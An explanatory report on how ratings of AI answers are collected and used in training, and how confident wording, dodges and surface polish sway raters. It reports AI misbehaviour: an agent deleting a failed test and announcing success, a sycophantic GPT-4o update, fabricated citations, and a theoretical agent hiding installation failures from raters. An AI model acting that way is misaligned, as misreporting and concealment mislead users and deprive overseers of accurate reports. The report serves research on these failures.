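# How confident wording and other surface features shape satisfaction ratings of AI answers

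## How AI answers are rated and what the ratings are used for

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to reply to almost any question. Most of what people ask has no answer key, so developers collect ratings to find out whether the replies are good. A rating is one recorded judgement of an answer. The rater may be the user who asked, a paid annotator, an expert in the subject or another AI model.

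Developers use ratings to decide which version of a model to release and to train the next one, and public leaderboards rank models by them. A preference that many raters share, such as one for confident wording, can therefore affect how released models answer.

### Thumbs, scores and choices

The simplest rating is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chat reply, but few people press it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. A random sample of 372 developers exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and rated roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, cautions that such data may overrepresent problem cases. Each rating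 in that study also applies to a whole conversation, so it is impossible to tell which reply prompted it.

A scale from one to five allows finer distinctions, but a single number still combines a user's opinions about different things. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examines a survey inside SAP's business software, where users pick a point between "Very dissatisfied" and "Very satisfied". Of the people whose written comment was negative, 22% still reported being satisfied. The survey concerns software, not AI answers, but people rating AI answers can also be satisfied overall while disliking the part they comment on.

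Developers also show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The rater's choice is called a preference. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used preferences to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared alternative replies and picked the more engaging one. The team relied on these choices more than on users' thumbs and emoji reactions, which stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

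Because so few users rate anything, some developers try to infer ratings from what users type next. Nam's team got a signal from about 8% of turns this way, more than thirteen times as many as from the rating buttons. The inferred ratings depend on what counts as approval. *WildFeedback* (2024), an early attempt using GPT-4, lists thanking the assistant among the signs of satisfaction. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) is stricter, and an AI model is first used to check whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. "Thanking the effort rather than the result" does not qualify. Only a clear verdict gets a score, from 100 for exactly right to 0 for wrong.

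Experts rate far fewer answers, usually to check other raters' work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate how many errors the paid annotators had missed. AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers, are among the cheapest raters. Meta's team used them to count, among other things, preachy replies and refusals of reasonable requests.

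### One choice and its three uses

Suppose a rater sees reply A from a new model and reply B from an older one, and picks A.

A user's choice between two answers can serve as a product metric. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs an A/B test before a release. It gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use the product. In such a test, a user's choice of answer A counts toward a percentage that the company considers when deciding whether to release the new model to everyone.

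A rating can also be a leaderboard vote. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a website where anyone can compare models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, the visitor votes, and then the names appear. A vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the ranking and that Arena's paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

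Arena's votes also have uses beyond its leaderboard. Arena tests unreleased models under code names and shares the conversations with the developers to help improve the models. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it told visitors that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release.

The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers gather many thousands of preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model gives each one a numerical score, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also train on synthetic examples that they generate from written rules, but Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role.

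The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for comparisons in pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function σ turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, then P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time.

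Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all pairs. Arena fits the same formula with one score per model instead of one per answer, and can add terms to correct for style.

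The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so no particular score means "correct". The formula also has no separate term for truth, so r reflects whatever influenced the raters. The reward model will tend to score true answers higher if raters picked A because it was true, and longer answers higher if they picked it because it was longer.

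A reward model also only approximates its raters' judgments, and hard training can exploit the places where the approximation is poor. Nie and colleagues saw this with the twelfth version of Meta's chat model. On requests from real users, the reward model scored the new version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. In the live test, however, the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

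The same kind of rating can be used both to train a model and to evaluate it, which removes a safeguard. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for an update of its GPT-4o model, then judged the update partly by A/B tests that also counted those ratings. The test results were good, and OpenAI released the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered and agreed with users too readily.

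### Correct, good-looking and satisfying

OpenAI says the qualities it tries to reward in answers include correctness, helpfulness and whether users like them. These are separate qualities, and a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating cannot measure all of them.

Correctness is whether an answer is true and answers the question, regardless of what the rater thinks of it. Perceived quality is how good the answer seems to the rater. Satisfaction is how pleased the rater is, and a satisfaction rating is a score for that. The three often go together. Much of the dissatisfaction in *WildFeedback* seems to come from factual problems, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct reply that is hard to follow, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

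A rater who cannot check an answer can only judge it by its surface features, which are properties visible without checking the content, such as tone, length, layout and fluency. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compare an answer saying that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" with one saying that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A reader without medical training learns less from the second but may still think an expert wrote it. Many surface features are easy to count with a short program, and Meta's team monitored them this way, recording how many emojis a reply contained or whether it used a stock phrase such as "I feel like".

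Expressions of confidence are the surface features that matter most in what follows. A hedge is wording that expresses doubt ("I'm not sure, but"), and some papers call it a weakener. A booster, or strengthener, expresses certainty ("definitely"). A plain statement has neither. Whether a hedge is a virtue depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. An assistant that says "I'm 70% sure" on a hundred questions is well calibrated if about seventy of the answers are correct. One answer on its own cannot show this. (Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" for something different, namely how often a model's preference departs from that of most human raters.)

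A non-answer is a reply that leaves the question open. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether the shop has paid her refund. The assistant would be giving a non-answer if it refused ("I can't discuss payments"), answered a different question ("Refunds usually take five working days"), replied vaguely ("Timing can depend on a number of factors"), or claimed without evidence that the matter was settled.

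Unfounded claims are the hardest to catch because they look like results. They rely on resolution wording, which says that a problem is solved or a task is done, whether or not it is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent converting a set of software tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) tests for such claims by comparing an agent's final report with the log of what it did, such as which files it opened. A user who reads only the report can't make that comparison.

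### An invented example: the refund

The refund question will be useful again, so here are the details, all of them made up. The customer asks, "Have you paid my refund?" The shop's account record shows that it approved the refund but has not yet sent the money. Four replies are possible:

| Reply | Wording | Status | What a rater can see without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "No, we have not paid your refund yet." | Correct | A direct answer |
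| Hedged | "I think we haven't paid it yet, but I'm not certain." | Correct | A direct answer, with doubt |
| Confident and wrong | "Yes, we have definitely paid your refund." | Wrong | A direct answer, with certainty |
| "Taken care of" | "I've looked into this and everything is taken care of." | Non-answer | Reassurance, but no yes or no |

A rater who sees only the conversation can see the hedge and the booster "definitely". A careful reader will also notice that the "taken care of" reply leaves out whether the money was sent, though a customer in a hurry may take it as a yes. But the rater cannot tell whether the plain reply or the confident one is true.

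The form of the rating changes this a little. Someone who rates the confident reply alone sees no sign that it is wrong. Someone who must choose between the confident reply and the plain one can see that they contradict each other, so at least one must be false, but still has to choose without knowing the facts. Tone is an obvious basis for that choice, and experiments have found that it sways raters. Expertise helps little without the record. A new clerk who has it open can settle the matter in seconds, but a refunds specialist or an AI judge who lacks it can no more tell which reply is right than the customer can.

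Hosking and colleagues found a milder form of the same difference when they asked paid annotators to mark errors in AI-written text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.94 on whether a reply was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Annotators can recognize a refusal just by reading it, but finding a false statement takes more work and sometimes requires documents they don't have. The important figure is therefore the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right.

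The example does not isolate the effect of wording. The confident reply gives good news and the plain one gives bad news, so a customer who prefers the confident reply may just be glad about the money. An experiment on wording has to keep the news the same and change only the tone. In a live product, both vary, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not show which one the customer was reacting to.

It is still reasonable for a shop to want satisfied customers, and the plain reply would be better with an apology and a date. Style can also help readers. A series of steps is easier to follow as a numbered list than as a dense paragraph. The problem is using satisfaction to measure correctness. Suppose the customer reads "everything is taken care of" when it isn't, presses thumbs-up and leaves. Her rating accurately reflects how she felt at that moment. But if the shop counts her question as answered,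 its figures are wrong, and a reward model trained on enough such ratings will score that sentence above an honest "not yet".

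## Theory: when ratings favour a confident guess over an honest "I don't know"

When a customer asks about her refund, an assistant that cannot see the shop's account record can either admit that it doesn't know or guess. If developers train the assistant on ratings, whichever option gets the higher average rating will become more common. Simple algebra shows which one that is.

### The guessing condition

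Let p be the chance that a guess is right and q the chance that a rater notices when it is wrong, so that q is one minus the false approval rate. Raters give r_good to an answer they believe is right, r_bad to one they can see is wrong, and r_none to an admission of ignorance. A guess gets r_bad only if it is wrong and the rater notices, which happens with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise it gets r_good. Its average rating is therefore

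r_good − (1 − p)q × (r_good − r_bad)

and this is higher than r_none when

(1 − p)q < (r_good − r_none) / (r_good − r_bad)

The left side is the chance that a rater catches an error in the guess. The right side is the points a rater takes off for "I don't know" divided by the points taken off for a visible error.

Suppose raters give 4 to an answer that seems right, 2 to an error they notice and 3 to an admission of ignorance. Guessing then earns a higher average rating than admitting ignorance if the chance that the guess is wrong and the rater notices is below (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. If raters notice 40% of errors (q = 0.4), that chance can never exceed 0.4, so guessing always rates higher. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong averages 3.2. If raters notice 80% of errors, guessing rates higher only if p, the chance that the guess is right, exceeds 0.375. An assistant that is 30% sure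 would average 2.88 by guessing, so it would do better to admit ignorance.

Spotting errors better helps only if raters prefer "I don't know" to an error they notice. If r_none is no higher than r_bad, the right side is at least 1. The left side is a probability that reaches 1 only when the guess is certain to be wrong and the rater is certain to notice. So any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know", even if raters catch every mistake.

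For the refund question, q is close to 0 for the customer and close to 1 for a clerk looking at the record. The customer may find out a week later that no money has come, but she will already have submitted her rating.

The condition treats q and r_good as fixed, although wording might change both. If the word "definitely" cut the share of errors that raters notice from 80% to 40%, guessing in the example would get a higher average rating at any confidence level, rather than only above 37.5%. The condition also assumes that raters never reject a right answer and that the assistant can't hedge its guess. Both assumptions can be relaxed. The value of r_none has to come from data, and later experiments measure how satisfied people are with refusals. If raters' scores favoured guessing and a model trained hard on those scores still learned to admit ignorance, the condition would be missing something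 important.

### What selection does to correctness

Developers usually choose among many answers, or many versions of a model, that differ by degrees in both correctness and style. A simple way to represent this is

R = C + λS

where R is the reward, C is correctness (for instance, the share of an answer's claims that are true), S is style, and λ is the weight that raters give to style. Assume that C and S are independent and normally distributed, with σ_C = 1 and λσ_S = 2. Differences in style then move the reward twice as much as differences in correctness do. The standard deviation of R is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24.

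Selection intensity measures how strict the choice is. It is the number of standard deviations by which the average reward of the chosen answers exceeds the average of the whole pool. For example, picking the best of four answers has an intensity of about 1.03. Under these assumptions, each unit of intensity raises average correctness by Cov(C, R)/σ_R. The covariance equals the variance of C, which is 1, so the gain is 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45. The gain in λS is 4/2.24 ≈ 1.79.

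Correctness therefore still improves, but 80% of the gain in reward comes from style. If raters had cared only about correctness, the same amount of selection would have raised it by 1 instead of 0.45. A developer who looks only at the reward sees it rise by 2.24 and cannot tell how much of that rise comes from correctness.

If correctness and style have correlation ρ, the covariance becomes 1 + 2ρ. When well-informed answers also tend to read better, ρ is positive and correctness rises faster, by 0.76 per unit at ρ = 0.5. When ρ is below −0.5, the covariance is negative and correctness falls as the reward rises, by 0.27 per unit at ρ = −0.7. This could happen with questions whose true answer is complicated, where an accurate reply needs caveats and a wrong one without them is more pleasant to read. In general, correctness starts to fall when ρ drops below −σ_C/(λσ_S), so the more weight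 raters put on style, the weaker the negative correlation needed to lower correctness.

Testing this requires measuring the correlation between correctness (C) and style (S) before any answers are selected. If C and S are independent in the full pool, keeping only the better-rated half produces a correlation of about −0.39 among the answers kept, because an answer with weak correctness needed strong style to be kept. A researcher who sampled only released answers could mistake that correlation for a conflict between style and truth.

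The normal distribution is also an assumption made for convenience, and intensive training can push a model towards answers unlike any in the original pool. Still, the arithmetic implies that if style and correctness are unrelated in the pool, training on ratings should make answers somewhat more accurate, though more slowly than training on correctness would. A clear fall in accuracy would count against this prediction.

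### Tests that never reward "I don't know"

Guessing can raise a score even when the grader has an answer key and marks every answer correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

They first explain where confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, come from. A model trained on text learns regular patterns such as spelling, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact like a birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Later training is meant to remove such falsehoods, and the authors' second argument explains why some survive.

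Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the guessing condition, this means q = 1 and r_none = r_bad = 0, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may be worse. An AI judge scores replies from 1 to 10, and the rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

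The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state the scoring rule in the question: a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Giving t points for "I don't know" and not penalising errors creates the same incentive.

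The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows that the scoring rule can change which model ranks first. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ordinary accuracy puts o4-mini first. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would rank first, scoring −4.8 per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

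The authors also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the same check raised all four models' scores. The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine which technique looks better, but not that past scoring made the models guess.

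The remedy also depends on graders catching errors. If they notice only a share q of them, the confidence threshold for guessing drops from t to 1 − (1 − t)/q. For example, a penalty of 3 points is meant to stop guesses below 75% confidence. If graders notice half the errors, it stops only those below 50%, and restoring the 75% threshold would take a penalty of 7. If they notice a quarter or fewer, the 3-point penalty stops no guesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that AI judges sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, especially long ones. Error penalties are therefore much easier to apply to a test with an answer key than to ratings from users who can't check the answers.

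### Objections to blaming the scoring

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives can't help because models can't detect gaps in their knowledge. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues text in a plausible way. It has to produce something, and its internal probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true. They say rewards can change the style of an answer, but only an outside check against a trusted database can eliminate falsehoods. They report that such a check prevented all false answers in their experiments.

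Incentives may still help if models can learn when to say "I don't know", although an outside check may well be more reliable. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can produce those words, and GPT-5-mini's results suggest that at least some models can learn to produce them in the right places. It declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini, while its accuracy was less than five points lower. If its abstentions had been unrelated to what it knew, its right answers should have fallen about as steeply as its wrong ones compared with o4-mini. Because these are two different models, the comparison can't show which part of their training made the difference.

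In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models follow a stated threshold. The main experiment used twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

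Telling the models how likely their answer was to be right hardly helped. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. The larger models in the Nature study usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the consistency check, all four still scored below a model that never answers when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. A fair scoring rule therefore gives developers a reason to train models to abstain when they should, but stating the rule in the prompt does not make models do so.

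It is harder to establish whether reward causes fabrication in the first place. Invented references look as good as real ones to a rater who doesn't check them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared how often open models invented references before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking explicitly for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

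Naboulsi had preregistered a more specific prediction about two kinds of question, those with a real but obscure source and those with no source. A model is unlikely to find a genuine reference for either kind, so ignorance alone should lead it to fabricate references at similar rates for both, while a learned incentive should lead to different rates. Post-training did not raise fabrication in the predicted pattern. Naboulsi concludes that reward may be the cause, but that models simply following a request for citations could explain the same results. Settling this would take an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

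The Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but argues, on commercial grounds, that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. In the guessing condition, this means that r_none is very low. Its evidence is an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings, even when the confident readings turned out to be wrong. This is suggestive, but people checking a display are in a different position from people who have asked a question and may act on the answer.

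The article's other point is that a model needs more computation to estimate its own uncertainty. The technique in the Nature study supports this, since it needed two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply needs only one answer.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does most of its work out of the user's sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what behaviour RLHF produces when raters see only part of what the agent did.

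In their model, everything an agent might do has a true value to the rater. The rater sees only some of it, such as a log, and imagines what could have produced that log. The apparent value is the average over those possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Standard RLHF learns the apparent value, because that is what drives the rater's choices. For any way of behaving, on average,

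apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If the behaviour that looks best to raters is worse than the behaviour that is truly best, raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less, which are the last two terms. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes raters think its work is better than it is. In the second case, overjustification, the agent gives up some true value to make a better impression, and an agent can do both.

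Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user wants to know about failures, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r points.

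After a hidden failure, the log ends with the message about the drivers, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Let h be the probability that the rater, seeing this log, suspects a hidden failure. The log's apparent value is 1 − h(5 + r), while an open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding therefore pays when

h < 5/(5 + r)

If r = 5, the agent learns to hide failures unless the rater thinks concealment is more likely than not. A hidden failure has a true value of −9, which is worse than that of an admitted one.

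More suspicious raters don't solve the problem. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 20% chance of success. Trying it is then worth −1 on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers and keep its 1 point. But if h is above 5/(5 + r), raters judge a log that stops there to be worse than one that shows a failure. The agent will therefore attempt the installation with every message visible, to prove that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, and it usually leaves the user with a failed installation.

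The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that comparison data is unlimited, and that raters choose by apparent value according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumes that developers treat raters as if they saw everything. When Lang and colleagues instead gave the training process an exact description of what the simulated rater saw and believed, training produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases, but real developers rarely have such a description.

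The equation holds by definition, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can show whether it matters in practice. One test would give some raters the short log and others the full record. If both groups preferred the same behaviour, hiding the rest of the record would be harmless. The theory would also matter much less if agents trained on short-log ratings were no more likely to hide failures than agents trained on ratings of full records.

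### The philosophical argument of "The Polite Liar"

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. Liars care what the truth is because they want to hide it, while bullshitters say whatever makes the right impression, without caring whether it is true. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces bullshit without anyone intending it, because the reward depends on the impression an answer makes.

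Three of the four premises are empirical: raters prefer fluent, confident answers and mark down admissions of ignorance; nothing else in the reward tracks truth; and training then makes models sound sure whether or not they have grounds. The fourth defines bullshit as speech in which the speaker's confidence depends on its effect on the audience instead of on evidence. This definition applies to language models only if the other three premises hold.

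DeVilling offers no new data for these claims. In one study cited in support, Ayers and colleagues (2023) found that evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients' questions over physicians' replies. The researchers did not check accuracy separately, so evaluators may have preferred the chatbot's style, its substance or both.

The second premise is the weakest. DeVilling writes that truth "carries no gradient" in the reward, meaning that making an answer truer never raises its score. That would be correct only if raters noticed no errors. If they catch even some, true answers score higher on average. In the selection example, correctness improved even though style counted for more. Developers can also reward correctness directly on questions that have an answer key. Most training therefore probably rewards truth at least somewhat.

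This criticism does not affect the essay's separate point that a model can be well calibrated internally and still mislead. If it correctly assigns each of fifty answers a 70% chance of being right but states them all without hedging, the reader cannot know that about fifteen are wrong. The calibration of the model's internal probabilities and the calibration of its wording therefore need separate measurements.

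*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) treats the arguments of DeVilling and of Kalai's team as complementary. They are compatible, since a model could learn to guess from benchmarks that have an answer key and to sound certain from raters who have none. But they predict different things. If scoring rules are the main cause of bluffing, adding error penalties to benchmarks should reduce it even if user ratings stay the same. If raters' taste for confidence is the main cause, bluffing should persist until the ratings change too. DeVilling's first premise can also be tested directly, by checking whether people who cannot verify an answer rate a confident guess above an honest "I don't know".

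## Experiments on people judging people: dodged questions and confident advice

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people judge answers they can't check. The speakers in their experiments were debaters, lecturers, witnesses and financial advisers, some of them fictional. The results bear on how often people notice that an answer has failed and how many points they take off for admitted doubt, which are both parts of the guessing condition.

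### A smooth answer to the wrong question

Politicians who want to avoid a question often answer a different one. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether listeners notice. In a mock debate, one candidate always gave the same speech about the cost of health care, and only the question before it changed. Some listeners heard a question about health care, which the speech answered directly, while others heard a question about illegal drugs, which it dodged. Afterwards, listeners had to pick which of four questions the candidate had been asked.

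In Study 1, 333 people watched the debate online. After the direct answer, 85% picked the right question, but only 45% did after the dodge. Most of the others thought the question had been about health care, as if they had inferred it from the answer. When 48 other people read that answer as text, 94% matched it to health care.

The same drop in recall appeared in all four studies:

| Study | Listeners | Recalled the question after a direct answer | Recalled it after the dodge about drugs |
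|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 85% | 45% |
| 2 | 243 | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | 275 | 84% | 67% |
| 4, question not on screen | 139 | 85% | 39% |
| 4, question on screen | 149 | 95% | 88% |

Listeners were more likely to recall the question if they had been told to watch for a dodge. Before the clip in Study 1, the researchers told some people to check whether the speakers answered their questions, an instruction that developers could also give to people rating AI answers. Of those who then heard the dodge, 69% recalled the question, compared with 39% of people given no particular instruction and 25% of people told to think about whether they liked the speakers. The difference between 39% and 25% was not statistically significant, so Rogers and Norton infer that people without instructions are mostly deciding whether they like the speaker. That inference is weak because each group had only about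 50 people.

Study 2 tested how far a speaker can stray from the question. Some listeners now heard a question about the War on Terror, and 70% of them recalled it. Listeners also rated the candidate from 1 to 6 on trust, liking, honesty and ability. His average rating was 3.46 when he answered directly, 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs and 2.75 when he dodged the one about terrorism. Only the rating for the terrorism dodge was significantly lower, statistically, than the rating for the direct answer.

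Study 3 compared a smooth dodge with a halting direct answer. In the new version, the candidate answered the health care question in the same words but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. He scored 2.78, while the smooth dodge scored 3.24 and the smooth direct answer 3.31. Hesitation therefore lowered his score by about half a point, far more than the 0.07 points he lost by changing the subject.

In Study 4, the text of the question stayed on screen while the candidate spoke, and recall of the question after the dodge rose from 39% to 88%. Some of that gain may be better memory, since people had longer to read the question. The study measured recall, not ratings, so it does not show whether listeners who could see the question also thought less of the candidate.

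### Why listeners let it pass

Rogers and Norton's explanation starts with the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle. Grice argued that people in conversation assume a speaker is trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. This assumption usually saves effort. A customer who asks whether the shop has paid her refund and hears "Refunds usually take five working days" will try to interpret the reply as relevant, and may conclude that the money is on its way. A reply about the shop's opening hours would be too unrelated to her question for her to interpret it this way.

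The other half of the explanation is limited attention. In a well-known experiment, many people counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Rogers and Norton think listeners are similarly busy judging the speaker, and so lose track of the question.

Rogers and Norton's data fit this explanation only partly. If dodges go unpunished because nobody notices them, people who remember the question should give lower ratings. That happened with the terrorism question, where recall and ratings correlated at −0.49. With the drugs question the correlation was only 0.08, and in Study 3 two thirds of those who heard the smooth dodge could name the question. Perhaps they remembered it but thought the speech was a fair reply. The candidate talks about people who can't afford the care they need, and a generous listener could take that to include treatment for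 addiction. Rogers and Norton say that the causal path needs more research. They add that their participants were spectators, and that someone who asked the question and wants the answer may listen more closely.

### Lectures and reasons without content

In a much older experiment, from 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give a meaningless lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as a mixture of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The actor gave it three times, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found it clear and stimulating, and none of them realized it was nonsense.

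The Doctor Fox study could not show why the audience rated the lecture favourably. It had no control group, the organizers had introduced the speaker as a world expert, and the questionnaire allowed only yes-or-no answers, which encourage people to agree. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students and removed these problems one at a time. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that Peer and Babad dropped the introduction, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree, and tried the film on a class that had studied game theory. The students still rated the lecture favourably.

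Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, a question the 1973 questionnaire had left out. Almost all said no. These students enjoyed the lecture and knew it had taught them nothing, whereas Naftulin's team had thought that satisfied audiences were under an illusion of having learned. A favourable rating therefore doesn't prove that an empty answer has fooled the rater, who may not have been asked about the content.

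Liveliness can also help people learn. Discover magazine describes a controlled follow-up in which 207 students watched lectures that varied in content and charm, then took a 26-question test. More content raised students' ratings when the delivery was dull but made no difference when it was charming. But students who saw the charming lectures also did better on the test, so those lectures partly deserved their higher ratings.

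People may respond to empty reasons as well as empty lectures. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people at a library photocopier and ask to go first. For a small favour, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the experimenter added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. For a larger favour, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one.

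This result is weak evidence that people respond to the form of a reason and ignore its meaning, though psychologists often cite it as proof. The groups for the small favour had 15 or 16 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% was from nine people to fourteen. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further photocopier experiments, with 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the result. In another of the paper's experiments, fewer people gave way to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason's meaning.

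This matters for the wording used to report that a customer's problem is resolved. A customer may read "everything is taken care of" attentively and believe the claim.

### The case for sounding sure

Confident people tend to be right more often than hesitant ones, though the link can be weak, so it is reasonable up to a point to use confidence as a clue. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, argue that people go further and rely on a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

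In a set of experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of 24 stocks was to rise. The advisers leaned the same way on every stock, so each was right on 18 of the 24. One adviser's estimates were fairly well calibrated. The other's were 15 percentage points more extreme, such as 80% where the first said 65%. Two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Many also believed that he had made more correct predictions.

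Price and Stone acknowledge that the students may have liked clear-cut forecasts more than confidence as such. If a stock went up, a forecast of 80% was closer to the truth than one of 65%. Judged one stock at a time, the overconfident adviser gave the better forecast 18 times out of 24, and his overconfidence shows only in the average over the whole list.

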